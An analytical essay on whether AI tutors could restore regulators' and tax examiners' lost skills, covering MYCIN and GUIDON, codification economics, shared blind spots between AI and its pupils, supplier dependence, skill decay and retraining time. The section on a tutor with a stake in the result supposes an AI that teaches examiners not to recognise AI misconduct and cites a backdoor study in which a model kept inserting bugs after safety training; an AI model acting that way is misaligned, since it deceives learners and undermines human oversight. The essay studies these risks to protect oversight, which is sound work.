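In the late 1970s a researcher at Stanford University tried to teach students using the rules in MYCIN, a medical program that worked out which organism was probably causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. Its builders had spent four years collecting about 450 rules from physicians, each in the form "if these things are true of the patient, conclude this". MYCIN solved cases well enough that teaching with its rules seemed to need little extra work.

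William Clancey took on that step with GUIDON, a program running by early 1979. As he explains in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, a student played a consultant. GUIDON described a patient, the student asked for more information and proposed causes, and the program compared the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's. Clancey reported that rules of this kind gave a tutor a good basis but were not enough on their own to make the knowledge accessible to students.

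A rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight puzzled him from the start. He knew what every word meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule didn't include this fact because MYCIN could give the right advice without it, but a student needs it to remember the rule and to judge when an exception might make sense.

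Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* sorts what was missing into three parts. Support is the reason a rule holds, like the blackened teeth. Structure is the set of categories that organise the subject, such as common and unusual causes of meningitis. Strategy is the plan for working through a case, including which possibility to test first and why. When several rules bore on the same question, MYCIN tried them in the order in which people had typed them in. A student who imitated it would have learned to ask sensible questions in an arbitrary order.

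The gaps could even lead the tutor to correct a student who was right. Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, describes a session about a 34-year-old who might have meningitis. The student suggested a bacterium and gave the patient's age as his reason. MYCIN had a rule linking that bacterium to patients aged 15 to 55, yet GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for it. The rule had other conditions that MYCIN had not yet settled, and GUIDON could not tell which condition was medically meaningful. In a rule about alcoholism, the patient's age served only to stop the program from asking whether a child drank too much. The physicians knew the difference between these two uses of age, but the rules recorded both the same way.

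This gives the sceptics only limited support, because the missing parts could largely be added. Clancey wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by tying each to a step in the usual course of an infection. In his next system, NEOMYCIN, he wrote out the strategy separately from the medical facts. In Collins's terms, much of the missing knowledge had been relational, since the people who wrote the rules had seen no need to record how they fitted the pieces together.

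Clancey also found that physicians often couldn't say why a rule they followed was correct. Dreyfus would expect that, but Clancey's less drastic explanation is that the steps between evidence and conclusion are the same in every case, so a practised doctor has no reason to go through them. She may not be able to supply the steps, but a textbook or a pharmacologist can. An office planning to record its experts should therefore look for the reasons elsewhere when an examiner can't give them.

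A harder problem is that writing knowledge down for use and writing it down for teaching have conflicting requirements. Clancey doubted that one set of rules could both lead quickly to a diagnosis and model the disease. A student needs the model to make sense of new facts, but reasoning from it every time would be slow. GUIDON couldn't teach well from MYCIN's rules, so an agency that already has excellent checklists can't assume that a tutor could teach from them.

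Ten years later he had moved closer to Collins's view. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and says it was really a set of representations of what three doctors knew. He had come to think that a student also has to learn how such representations relate to medical practice, including who drew up a classification of diseases, when it misleads, and how doctors settle their disagreements about it. He also saw a drawback in spelling things out. If a rule of thumb comes with a list of conditions for its use, somebody must check them each time, and the rule no longer applies in cases the list's author didn't foresee.

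He wrote that if he were starting again, he would show students what MYCIN could do, then challenge them to defeat it by bringing cases from the clinic and explaining why it failed. That exercise is close to oversight. A tax agency could set it for recruits now, using the model that selects returns for audit, provided it still had someone who could tell a real failure from a recruit's mistake.

### Whether writing it down was ever worth the cost

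The economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* that much of what people call tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done so because the effort would cost more than it returned. They also note that a group may seem to work by instinct when its members share a codebook that they learned long ago and no longer consult. The doctors who couldn't explain the tetracycline rule fit this second description well.

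Suppose a bank examiner needs 40 hours, at $100 an hour, to write a good guide to suspicious valuations, and the guide saves each recruit 10 hours at $50 an hour. The guide costs $4,000 and saves $500 per recruit. With five recruits it loses money, so her knowledge stays unwritten. With twenty it saves $10,000 and is worth writing. If recording and drafting software cut the cost to $1,000, the guide would pay for itself even with five.

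Technical change has generally made codification cheaper, according to Cowan and Foray's *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge* (1997), which divides the process into building a model of the activity, creating a language for it, and writing the messages. AI systems that transcribe interviews and draft manuals should help most with the writing. GUIDON's difficulty came at an earlier stage. The physicians had already produced hundreds of messages, but Clancey took years to find the categories that made them teachable.

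Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, reply that the economists blur the difference between knowing facts and knowing how to do something. A guide to valuations passes on the facts about valuers, but a recruit who has read it still has to become good at spotting them. Johnson and colleagues add that a body of knowledge can rarely be codified completely without changing it, since most useful knowledge mixes the two forms, and reject the assumption that codifying is always progress.

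That last objection carries more weight in oversight. Once examiners write down that identical misspellings suggest forged notes, a bank that obtains the guide will vary them. A check that examiners share only in conversation is harder for the people they examine to learn. Managers may also be tempted to stop sending recruits out with experienced staff once there is a manual, because the office still seems to have the knowledge.

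Despite their papers' titles, both sides accept that much unwritten knowledge could be written down, and the economists make a sound case for paying experts to do it. Johnson and colleagues have the better argument on whether the written version can replace the expert, because saving reading time doesn't show how well people perform unaided. How much knowledge past efforts to record experts have preserved has to be judged from measured results.

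### Patterns that nobody has stated

Machine learning offers a way to capture examiners' judgement without interviewing them. A regulator could give a model 50,000 old loan files with the grades that examiners assigned, and train it to find whatever features predict the grades. This avoids Polanyi's difficulty, because a decision reflects everything the examiner relied on, including what she couldn't have told anyone. It also avoids Dreyfus's objection to rule-based programs, since nobody writes the rules. The IRS models described earlier draw on past results in roughly this way.

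Language models also cast doubt on Collins's forecast. His examples of collective knowledge include the rules of language, and in 2010 it was reasonable to think that machines couldn't acquire those without taking part in society. Language models now write fluently after training mostly on text. A defender of Collins could say that the models draw on a society's records without taking part in the society. That reply is weaker for language, which has an enormous written record, than for bank regulation, where examiners often settle what counts as too tidy in conversations nobody transcribes.

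But people don't learn a pattern just because a model has learned it. A recruit may match the veteran's grades while he can see the model's flags and, like the tax examiner with her assistant, be no better once they are gone. Reading the model wouldn't help him, because what it learned is spread across a vast number of numerical settings that mean nothing individually. GUIDON's students had an easier task, since MYCIN's rules were in something close to English, but the rules still didn't include the reasons behind them.

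A teacher could use the model more indirectly, to pick out pairs of files that look alike to a beginner but that the veteran graded differently, so that the recruit practises on the cases where her judgement mattered. Nobody has to put the difference into words, which makes this a less laborious version of what Fletcher and Morrison proposed. A researcher could also change one feature of a file at a time and see whether the grade changes. If the model no longer grades a file as suspicious once the repeated misspelling is corrected, he has found something he can write down. The model might also produce an explanation, but that could be a plausible afterthought, as the examiner's was. The test in every case is whether recruits who learn this way grade new files better without the model than recruits who don't.

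None of these methods captures the moving threshold. A model trained on old grades reproduces the standard that examiners shared when they gave them. When the new software makes every file neat, the model has to be retrained on new grades from people who have noticed the change and worked out what it means. IRS officials worry about a version of this problem, having too few new audits to retrain on. If examiners have spent the intervening years accepting the model's flags, their new grades will largely repeat the model's.

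## The case that learning from the same AI keeps the dependence

Suppose the tax agency finds that its examiners now mostly repeat the model's judgements, and decides that they should be able to work without it. The most convenient teacher would be an AI tutor from its current supplier, running on the same model. Some sceptics accept that such a tutor could teach quickly, but think it would leave the agency nearly as dependent as before.

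They argue that staff who have lost a skill, or never had it, cannot tell when their teacher is wrong. A learner who absorbs the AI's errors then stops being a second check on it. The office also still depends on the supplier, now for training as well as for its work. Finally, if the AI pursues aims of its own, or its maker has an interest in the outcome, the AI helps shape the standards officials will use to judge it.

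Nobody seems to have published the argument as a whole. Its parts come from writing on deskilling, software reliability, gradual loss of human control, and firms' influence over their regulators. Most of this writing is about people who work alongside AI, so applying its claims to people who learn from AI is partly inference.

### Learners who cannot spot the teacher's mistakes

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) both raise the concern that oversight weakens when people lose skills or never learn them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the warning most relevant to teaching, that people may lose the ability to recognise when an AI's advice is inappropriate. A learner who doesn't notice that she is out of her depth will carry on without asking anyone for help.

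If the recruit questions a restaurant's tidy costs and the tutor tells him they are normal for the trade, he has no earlier returns to check the answer against. The answer will probably also be clear and confident. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) raises the concern that learners may take fluency as a sign of correctness.

Such mistakes reach learners. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) reports on 70 students who received feedback from a language model on a mock statistics exam. Of 2,389 pieces of feedback, 167 (7%) contained errors, although the instructors had given the model the correct answers. The errors occurred in 25 of the 38 tasks, and some could give a student a misconception without the student noticing. Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, but a tax tutor would also have to comment on tax returns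 that have no answer key.

People may also rely on AI most where they are least able to check it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months. In the last round, 74% used AI for difficult problems and 57% for simple ones, while confidence in being able to prove an answer correct had fallen for the harder problems. This is only weak evidence, because the last round had 23 people and the survey had no comparison group.

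But "cannot tell" is too strong as a general claim. The veteran whose skill has decayed may still recognise a bad argument that she could no longer construct herself. Closed audits also provide verdicts that don't depend on the tutor. If the tutor calls a return clean and the taxpayer later admitted to hiding income, even a beginner can see the mistake. The danger is greatest for returns that nobody examined, because there is no outcome to check the tutor against.

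Having the tutor wait until the learner commits to an answer is a common safeguard against copying, but the tutor may then repeat her answer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a trial in which an AI model and a clinician each listed possible diagnoses. In a later analysis of 58 cases, the model's list included all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first. A tutor that behaves this way may agree with an examiner's mistake after she explains it. A designer could have the tutor record its own assessment before it sees hers.

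### When the checker learns the blind spots

Amoei and colleagues, who study AI in medicine, also argue that a second check helps only if it "fails differently from the first". An examiner who picks up the AI's errors while learning from it fails in the same places.

Take 1,000 violations, of which the AI misses 5%, or 50. An examiner who works independently misses 20%. She therefore misses 10 of the AI's 50, and together they miss 1% of the total. Now suppose she has learned from the AI and has taken over half of its blind spots. She misses all of those 25 violations, and 5 of the other 25, so 30 get past both:

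0.05 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.03

She and the AI together now miss three times as many violations as before. Her own misses rise only from 200 to 220 of the 1,000, because she still catches four in five of the 950 violations that the AI also catches.

| Share of the AI's blind spots she has taken over | Missed by the examiner | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1% |
| A quarter | 21% | 2% |
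| Half | 22% | 3% |
| All | 24% | 5% |

In the bottom row, the examiner still scores respectably on her own but adds nothing to what the AI catches. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes the same limit for AI programs that review code written by closely related programs. The joint miss rate of the two programs approaches that of either one alone.

An ordinary accuracy test would barely show the change. Out of 200 violations, she would miss about 40 before the course and 44 after it, and chance alone often shifts that count by six. To be fairly sure of detecting a rise from 20% to 22%, the agency would have to test her on roughly 6,500 violations each time. A test of only the violations that the AI had missed would show the loss quickly, since she would miss about 5 out of 25 before the course and 15 after it. But to collect those 25, the agency would have to find about 500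 violations without the AI's help. Drills that monitor staff for over-reliance, which Bengio and colleagues list among the proposed remedies, would catch an examiner who accepts whatever the AI tells her, but they could miss one who has learned the AI's errors and makes them on her own.

Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to count shared errors directly before it adopts an AI model, by having clinicians and the model judge the same cases separately. They calculate that if clinicians erred on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%, a clinician and model whose errors were unrelated would pass their suggested threshold in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. They know of no hospital that has published such a count, and a small inspectorate could hardly have the resources for one.

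The arithmetic flatters the sceptics in one respect, since it starts from an examiner whose errors have nothing to do with the AI's. Ghanem (2026), a computer scientist, explains in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* why that is unusual, using a formula from software reliability that also fits two checkers:

share missed by both = (AI's miss rate × examiner's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two tend to fail on the same cases. It is zero when their errors are unrelated and usually positive otherwise, because some cases are hard for everybody. For the examiner who took over half the blind spots, the product of the two miss rates accounts for 1.1 points of the 3%, and the covariance for the other 1.9.

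*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) gives an idea of how much people's judgements overlap with AI's before either has taught the other. People and four AI models tried to tell real legal evidence from synthetic images. On a scale where 1 means that two judges were right and wrong on the same images, the overlap was 0.26 to 0.34 between people and each model, and 0.66 to 0.84 between the models. With the miss rates above, a correlation of 0.3 would let about 3.6% of violations past both checkers, compared with 3% in the example. If the overlap is similar for tax returns, examiners have less independence to lose than the sceptics suppose, but they could still lose much of it if AI teaching raised the overlap towards the level found between the models.

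Some differences between people and AI would be especially useful to a tax office. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI models checking clinical notes are weak at noticing what a note leaves out, and that five kinds of remedy did not fix this. In a separate study, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose. But unreported income is an omission, and a recruit who learned to examine returns from an AI with this weakness might learn to check every line without asking what was missing.

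*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) reports a simulation of errors in US food-assistance payments. With an AI that flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the accuracy target by reviewing its flags alone, and 25 reached it by adding ordinary human review. The additional eight reached it because reviewers could find errors in cases the AI had not flagged. Reviewers who had learned to look for the same errors as the AI would find fewer of these.

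How many blind spots learners really take over is a matter for experiments, and the half in the example is only an illustration.

### One supplier for the work and the teaching

Governments already buy AI on terms that make it natural to get training from the same supplier. In June 2026, Anthropic agreed to sell its AI assistant, Claude, to California's state agencies at half price. The deal includes free training for staff, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic partners with California to expand AI use by government workers* (2026). The training presumably covers how to use Claude, but an agency short of instructors could easily ask Anthropic to teach the agency's own subject too.

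Low AI prices may not last. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced its $1-a-year price with usage-based charges at half the standard rate. By then, according to the government's purchasing agency, 3.5 million federal employees had used ChatGPT. A tutor that cost almost nothing when an agency adopted it could become a real expense after the human instructors had left.

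Access can also end for reasons unrelated to teaching. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reports that the Trump administration told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to lift restrictions on military use. Courts later limited the ban, and in October Anthropic announced a wider discount deal covering all three branches of government. An agency that relied on Claude for both training and daily work could have lost both at once.

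Gan and Gan (2026) explain in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* why an office would let this happen. While an automated checker works well, extra human skill catches few additional errors, so an office that weighs costs sensibly pays for less of it. In their numerical illustration, a better checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it is running, and the office stops routine practice. When the checker fails, the office's staff detect 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% in the office with the worse checker.

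In that illustration the gap shrinks to 6 points within ten periods because retraining starts at once, which it cannot do if the tutor runs on the system that has just failed. Gan and Gan also point out that training takes time to have an effect, so a promise to retrain is no substitute for skilled staff. If new training takes four periods to have an effect and staff lose a tenth of their skill each period, an office must start with about 37% more skill than its minimum. This reserve is more important when one supplier provides both the system and the tutor, but the apparent ease of AI teaching makes it tempting to do without one.

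Over a longer period the office may also lose people who can teach. *The generative paradox* (2026) lists teaching successors among the abilities that can shrink when people delegate many small tasks to AI, each for a good reason. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a related process in which firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in human ability at it, which makes AI more likely to take it over.

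This part of the argument is sound about incentives but less convincing about offices being trapped with one supplier. Several suppliers compete for government work, so an office could switch AI tutors even though it can't replace a retired expert. How easily it could switch depends largely on who owns the exercises, the answer keys and the records of each learner's progress. If the office left these with its old supplier, it would have to start again.

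### A tutor with a stake in the result

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that the AI industry has gained influence over which AI risks researchers study, similar to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Among about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025, they found 10 on threats to users' thinking and mental health, including deskilling. They list industry's hold on academic research as one of five possible reasons there were so few, and acknowledge that the list rests largely on their own perception.

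That kind of influence works by omission, and a tutor could have the same effect. An AI company pays taxes, and its tutor might teach examiners to audit technology firms. Without teaching anything false, the tutor could give plenty of exercises on travel expenses and few on how such firms move profits abroad. Nobody at the company would have to intend this, since the same imbalance could arise from the material the developers happened to have.

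The tutor could also affect what examiners regard as normal. If recruits take their doubts about a file to the tutor instead of to older colleagues, they learn the office's standard from the tutor's responses, and after a few years the office may have no other standard. Kulveit and colleagues write that when people do review AI-driven decisions in government, their review "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". They mean AI that helps the reviewers, but the dependence would be deeper if AI had also taught the reviewers what to look for.

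A tutor with aims of its own is a more speculative case. It might teach everything well except how to recognise one sort of misconduct by AI systems, and a test of overall accuracy would barely show the gap. Ghanem cites a preprint in which researchers deliberately trained a model to insert exploitable bugs under a particular condition, and the model kept doing so after safety training. The result shows that developers may fail to remove such a fault, but not that any tutor has one. There seems to be no documented case of a tutor misleading its students for its own ends.

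People who cheat could exploit a blind spot shared by the AI and its pupils without the AI's help. The 3% in the example is based on the assumption that violations fall into that blind spot by accident. If tax preparers discovered the blind spot and moved another 100 of the 1,000 violations into it, 130 would get past both the AI and its pupils instead of 30.

How much a supplier's interests matter depends on what the office does. A restaurant inspectorate has no reason to think that the maker of its AI tutor cares how kitchens are graded. A regulator of AI companies clearly has a conflict of interest to manage, and a court may too. Anthropic's October deal makes its products available to the judicial branch while the company is in litigation with the government, though the people handling the case may not use them. Courts already bar people from judging their own cases, and they could also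 bar the use of a party's product in that party's case.

### Replies that need no experiment

Human teachers make mistakes too, and their students learn them. Ghanem recalls a well-known 1980s experiment in which people independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than chance would predict because, he says, "people trained alike make similar mistakes in the same hard places". Textbooks can spread an error across a whole profession. It would be unreasonable to reject an AI tutor because it is sometimes wrong.

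But it matters whose errors a learner picks up. Suppose a veteran passes on her blind spots to a recruit, who then misses 22% of violations, the same share as the examiner who learned from the AI. If the veteran's blind spots are unrelated to the AI's, the recruit and the AI together miss 1.1% of violations, compared with 3% for the AI and its own pupil. The difference would be smaller in practice because AI models learn some human mistakes from human writing. A veteran also teaches only a handful of people, whereas one AI tutor could give the same blind spot to every new examiner in the country. A textbook could too, but critics can read a textbook, and usually only the learner sees what a tutor tells them.

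Another reply is that an office can end a dependence on AI for training more easily than a dependence on AI for daily work. If the tutor goes down for a month, a course starts late, whereas the work stops without the system that selects returns. Training also has a natural end. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that AI agents give junior staff templates and partial solutions, then withdraw this help as the juniors show they can manage. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write mainly about catastrophic risks in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, but they point out that delegation need not become permanent as long as people keep the power to decide, a replacement to turn to and institutions that can change the arrangement.

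This is a good answer to the worry about suppliers if the office keeps a few people who can teach and does its daily work without the same AI. A graduate who goes straight from the tutor to an assistant built on the same model still depends on that model. The answer also doesn't address errors the examiner has already learned, which stay with her after the subscription ends. Whether she keeps making the effort to work things out herself is a separate problem.

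Optimists can also point out, correctly, that an imperfect check is better than none. In the example the pair misses 3% of violations, and the AI alone would miss 5%. But the office may already have an examiner, and the course could make the pair worse. Suppose that before the course she missed 40% of violations, independently of the AI, so that together they missed 2%. Suppose also that the course halves her misses elsewhere but she picks up half of the AI's blind spots. She then catches 78% of violations on her own, up from 60%, but the pair misses 3%. By the table above, the pair does worse than before if she picks up more than a quarter of the blind spots. Even then she would be more useful on days when the AI was down, and an examiner whose skill decayed through following the AI may have had little independence left to lose.

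A weak check can also do harm if people trust it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 survey by Green of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require, and that such policies can lend legitimacy to flawed systems and create a false sense of security. A tax agency that believes its examiners and its AI together miss 1% of violations, when they really miss 3%, may cut back on random audits to save money, even though those audits are its best chance of discovering the error.

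## How much of a rebuild is teaching time

If a tax agency kept its random audits, they might show that its examiners now notice little that the AI misses. The agency would then have to rebuild their skill, and how much an AI tutor could speed that up depends on how much of the rebuild is learning. That share varies with the staff, because people who once had a skill usually regain it faster than newcomers acquire it.

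### What is left of a forgotten skill

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this difference in the 1880s, with himself as the only subject. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables until he could recite them, waited for anything from twenty minutes to a month, and timed himself learning the same lists again. Psychologists call the proportion of time he gained "savings":

savings = (first learning time − relearning time) ÷ first learning time

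If a list took 20 minutes to learn in March and 16 minutes to relearn in April, the savings were 20%, roughly what Ebbinghaus found after a month. After a day, he found savings of about a third.

Savings can reveal knowledge that an ordinary test misses, since someone who fails to recall a list may still relearn it faster than she would learn a new one. A veteran examiner might score no better than a recruit on the day the agency switches off its AI, but well above him within a few weeks. If the agency tested her only on that first day, it would overestimate how much retraining she needs.

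Ebbinghaus's experiments are a poor basis for estimating how quickly tax examiners relearn their work, because he used nonsense syllables that took minutes to learn. Someone who examined returns for fifteen years probably retains more. But the more a veteran retains, the less time a tutor can save. Suppose a recruit needs 400 hours of instruction and a veteran needs 60% less, or 160 hours. A tutor that halves both figures saves the recruit 200 hours and the veteran 80. The most striking results for tutors, including the Navy's, come from beginners, who have the most to gain.

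### Which skills fade fastest

Most research on skill decay measures how much people lose rather than how quickly they recover. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles in which people learned something, went without using it, and then took a test. After more than a year, the average loss was about 1.4 standard deviations (the paper's detailed results give 1.3). A loss of 1.4 would put an average learner below about 92% of people who had just finished training.

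People lost more skill on mental tasks than on physical ones, with average losses of 1.15 and 0.75. They also lost more on tasks judged by accuracy (1.00) than on those judged by speed (0.32). Both comparisons are bad news for oversight bodies, because examining a tax return is mental work judged mainly by accuracy.

The evidence is more limited than the number of results suggests. About 88% of the results came from laboratory studies, and half of those in the main analysis involved gaps of between a day and a week. Only three involved gaps of more than a year. The average loss was larger for gaps of up to a week (1.01) than for gaps of one to three months (0.65), which must reflect differences between the studies, since memory doesn't improve with disuse.

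Knowledge and skills from workplace training seem to decay less. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which pooled 111 results from 35 manuscripts, puts the average loss at 0.38, compared with 0.95 in Arthur and colleagues' review. It also found no clear linear relationship between the length of the gap and the loss, so an agency can't simply look up how many months its staff can go without practice.

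A larger and newer review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), does give such figures, but for skills that involve some physical movement. Across 1,344 results from 457 reports, people lost half of their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months without use, and half of their gains in speed after about thirteen. These figures may apply to a food inspector who takes temperature readings and swabs, but they are a poor guide to how quickly an examiner loses the ability to spot suspicious accounts.

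*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), an earlier and longer version of that review, gives examples from jobs in which people go a long time without using a skill. In one study, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certifying. The US Army has long been interested in the problem because it may call up reservists who have hardly practised since their initial training. Tatel also cites evidence that simple refresher exercises often failed to restore soldiers' skill at tasks such as operating a tank's gunner position. People may therefore need more than a quick refresher, even if they relearn faster than they first learned.

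What helps people recover is less certain. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 0.94 when the later test conditions resembled those of the training and 2.07 when they differed, although the second figure rests on only four results. If that holds for examiners, a refresher course should use the agency's own forms and incomplete files, with no AI flags on the screen. Arthur and colleagues also found little effect from overlearning, which means continuing to practise a task after one can already do it, but only 30 of their results included any information on it. Earlier reviewers had thought overlearning was the strongest protection against skill loss.

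*Procedural skill retention and decay* points out that people start relearning during the test meant to measure what they have kept, so a long test understates the loss. An agency could give an examiner whose skills have faded twenty old returns and score the first five separately from the last five. The first score would show what she had kept, and any rise in the second would give an early idea of how fast she was relearning.

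*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises 2014 work by Casner and colleagues, who found that pilots used to automated cockpits largely kept their manual flying skills but got worse at keeping track of the aircraft's situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. This fits the gap between physical and mental tasks in the older review. It suggests that an examiner whose skills have faded might fill in her audit papers as neatly as before but be worse at choosing which return to open.

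The skills that pilots lost mostly involve diagnosis, and the Navy's tutor and the Air Force's Sherlock were both most effective at teaching people to diagnose faults. A tutor may therefore be well suited to teaching the skills that need relearning, even if it doesn't help with the rest of the job.

### An accounting firm that had to relearn

The most detailed account of a workplace recovering a skill it had lost to software is of a Finnish firm with nearly 1,000 employees that keeps other companies' books. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues described it in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and returned to it in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). The firm's work includes recording how its clients' buildings, vehicles and machines lose value. Finnish rules for a company's accounts differ from those for its tax return, so the two sets of figures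 diverge. Accountants have to track the difference every year, because it is very hard to trace once it has built up over several years.

In 2008 the firm bought a program that did this work and produced a report laid out like the tax office's own form. (The firm used it for more than a decade according to the earlier paper, and for seven years according to the later one.) The program was reliable, the tax office sent fewer queries, and the accountants stopped checking the results even though they remained legally responsible for them. When queries arrived, one accountant copied and pasted the replies the program suggested.

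The firm had taken some precautions. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely opened the explanations. One member of staff attended outside courses and passed on changes in the rules, but a colleague often tuned out because she knew the software would already have them. An agency that hopes its staff will learn from an AI tutor alongside their daily work should expect similar inattention unless it sets aside time for the tutor and tests the results.

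In 2015 the managers moved everything to a single accounting system, which did not do this job. The accountant who had attended the courses left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began to ask why the balance sheets did not match. The accountants had left out a step they did not know existed, because the old program had always done it for them. They had heard the new system's suppliers or planners mention a "luxury feature" that the firm chose not to include, but nobody had realised it was the missing step.

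The firm called in consultants from the old program's supplier, who traced the errors and produced correct reports. To regain the skill, the accountants then compared their own calculations with old client records that they could still open in the program, and copied its forms into spreadsheets to work out how it had reached its answers. They read the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments, and wrote manuals as they went. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent staff to courses at the chamber of commerce, and this time attendance was compulsory.

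Late in 2016, more than a year after the change, accountants were still telling Rinta-Kahila and colleagues that they struggled. By the middle of 2017, the researchers report, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Recovering most of the skill for one task in one profession therefore took roughly two years, and perhaps longer, because the researchers relied on interviews rather than tests and give no date for full recovery.

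It is unclear how much of that time a tutor could have saved. It would have saved none in the months before anybody noticed the errors, because the accountants could not have asked for lessons on a step they had never heard of. Once they knew what was missing, a tutor could have given them worked examples much faster than they could extract them from old files, but that would have depended on somebody who still understood the method, as the supplier did. The firm was also lucky that the tax office sent its mistakes back, since an inspectorate that passes a dangerous kitchen may hear nothing until people fall ill.

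The case could have tested savings directly, because one of the accountants had done the work by hand for years before the program arrived, while another had joined at about the time it was introduced and never learned to do it that way. They went through the recovery side by side, but the researchers don't report how long each took. Only three people at the firm had worked closely with both systems, so even that comparison would have been little more than an anecdote.

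The managers concluded that every team should hold the knowledge itself instead of relying on one person, but they also set about automating the repetitive parts of the job again. The accountants' own manager valued the know-how that came back, but pointed out that profit margins in his business were too thin for this much work by hand.

### Where the months go

An agency rebuilding its skills spends calendar time on hiring, which includes advertising, interviewing and vetting, and on running courses. Recruits then work on real cases while someone experienced checks what they do, and some of that period is spent waiting for unusual cases to turn up.

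Courses are often the smaller part of training. Trainee air traffic controllers in the United States spend a few months at the Federal Aviation Administration's academy, then commonly two years or more qualifying on live traffic at the tower or radar centre where they will work. Inspectors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors, take courses but must also accompany qualified inspectors at plants and satisfy a board of examiners before they inspect alone. Tax agencies also combine classes with audits supervised by an instructor.

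An AI tutor would not speed up vetting, but it could plausibly shorten courses a good deal. Its effect on supervised casework is the hardest to estimate, because casework teaches several things at once. A trainee tax examiner learns to spot a false deduction, which a tutor could teach from closed files. She also learns how to question a taxpayer who has brought a lawyer, when to give up on a doubtful point, and what her colleagues regard as a reasonable query. Some of the supervised time also protects the agency, which would not want a beginner to close a large case alone, however well she did in training.

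Waiting for rare cases is where simulation should help most. Suppose that one return in 200 involves a particular kind of fraud, and that a trainee examines 50 returns a year. In three and a half years she will see 175 returns. Her chance of never meeting the fraud at all is:

(1 − 1/200)¹⁷⁵ ≈ 0.42

So about four trainees in ten would finish without having seen it, and most of the others would have seen it only once or twice. A tutor could show every trainee ten examples in a week. Airlines train pilots for engine failures in simulators for the same reason. Closed files would also give trainees the answers while they still remember their reasoning.

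### A sixty-month illustration

The following figures are invented, to show how the parts combine. Suppose it takes an agency 60 months to turn a vacancy into an examiner who can work alone, of which 6 go to hiring, 12 to courses and 42 to supervised casework. Let *a* be the share of the course time that a tutor saves, *b* the share of casework that simulated cases replace, and *s* the months that trainees spend on the simulated cases. Then:

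total months = 6 + 12(1 − *a*) + 42(1 − *b*) + *s*

| What the tutor does | Hiring | Courses | Supervised casework | Simulated cases | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 12 | 42 | 0 | 60 | none |
| Halves the courses | 6 | 6 | 42 | 0 | 54 | 10% |
| Removes the courses entirely | 6 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 48 | 20% |
| Halves the courses and replaces a third of casework | 6 | 6 | 28 | 0 | 40 | 33% |
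| The same, if the simulated cases take four months | 6 | 6 | 28 | 4 | 44 | 27% |

Halving course time would be a remarkable achievement for a tutor, but it would save the agency only a tenth of the total rebuild time. Even a tutor that taught the courses instantly would save only a fifth, because speeding up one part of a process can't save more than the time that part used to take.

Larger savings have to come from casework. The 33% in the table depends on trainees doing the simulated cases in spare hours, without extending the rebuild. If those cases take four months of full-time work, the saving falls to 27%. Sherlock's 20 to 25 hours suggest that such practice can take very little time when it concentrates on rare faults. But replacing a third of casework would probably also mean replacing common cases, where a tutor has less of an advantage because trainees see plenty of them anyway.

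The share of a rebuild spent on teaching matters more than its total length. If courses took 30 of the 60 months, halving them would save a quarter of the time. An agency could gain a lot from a good tutor if its training is mostly classroom work, which it can check from its own timetable.

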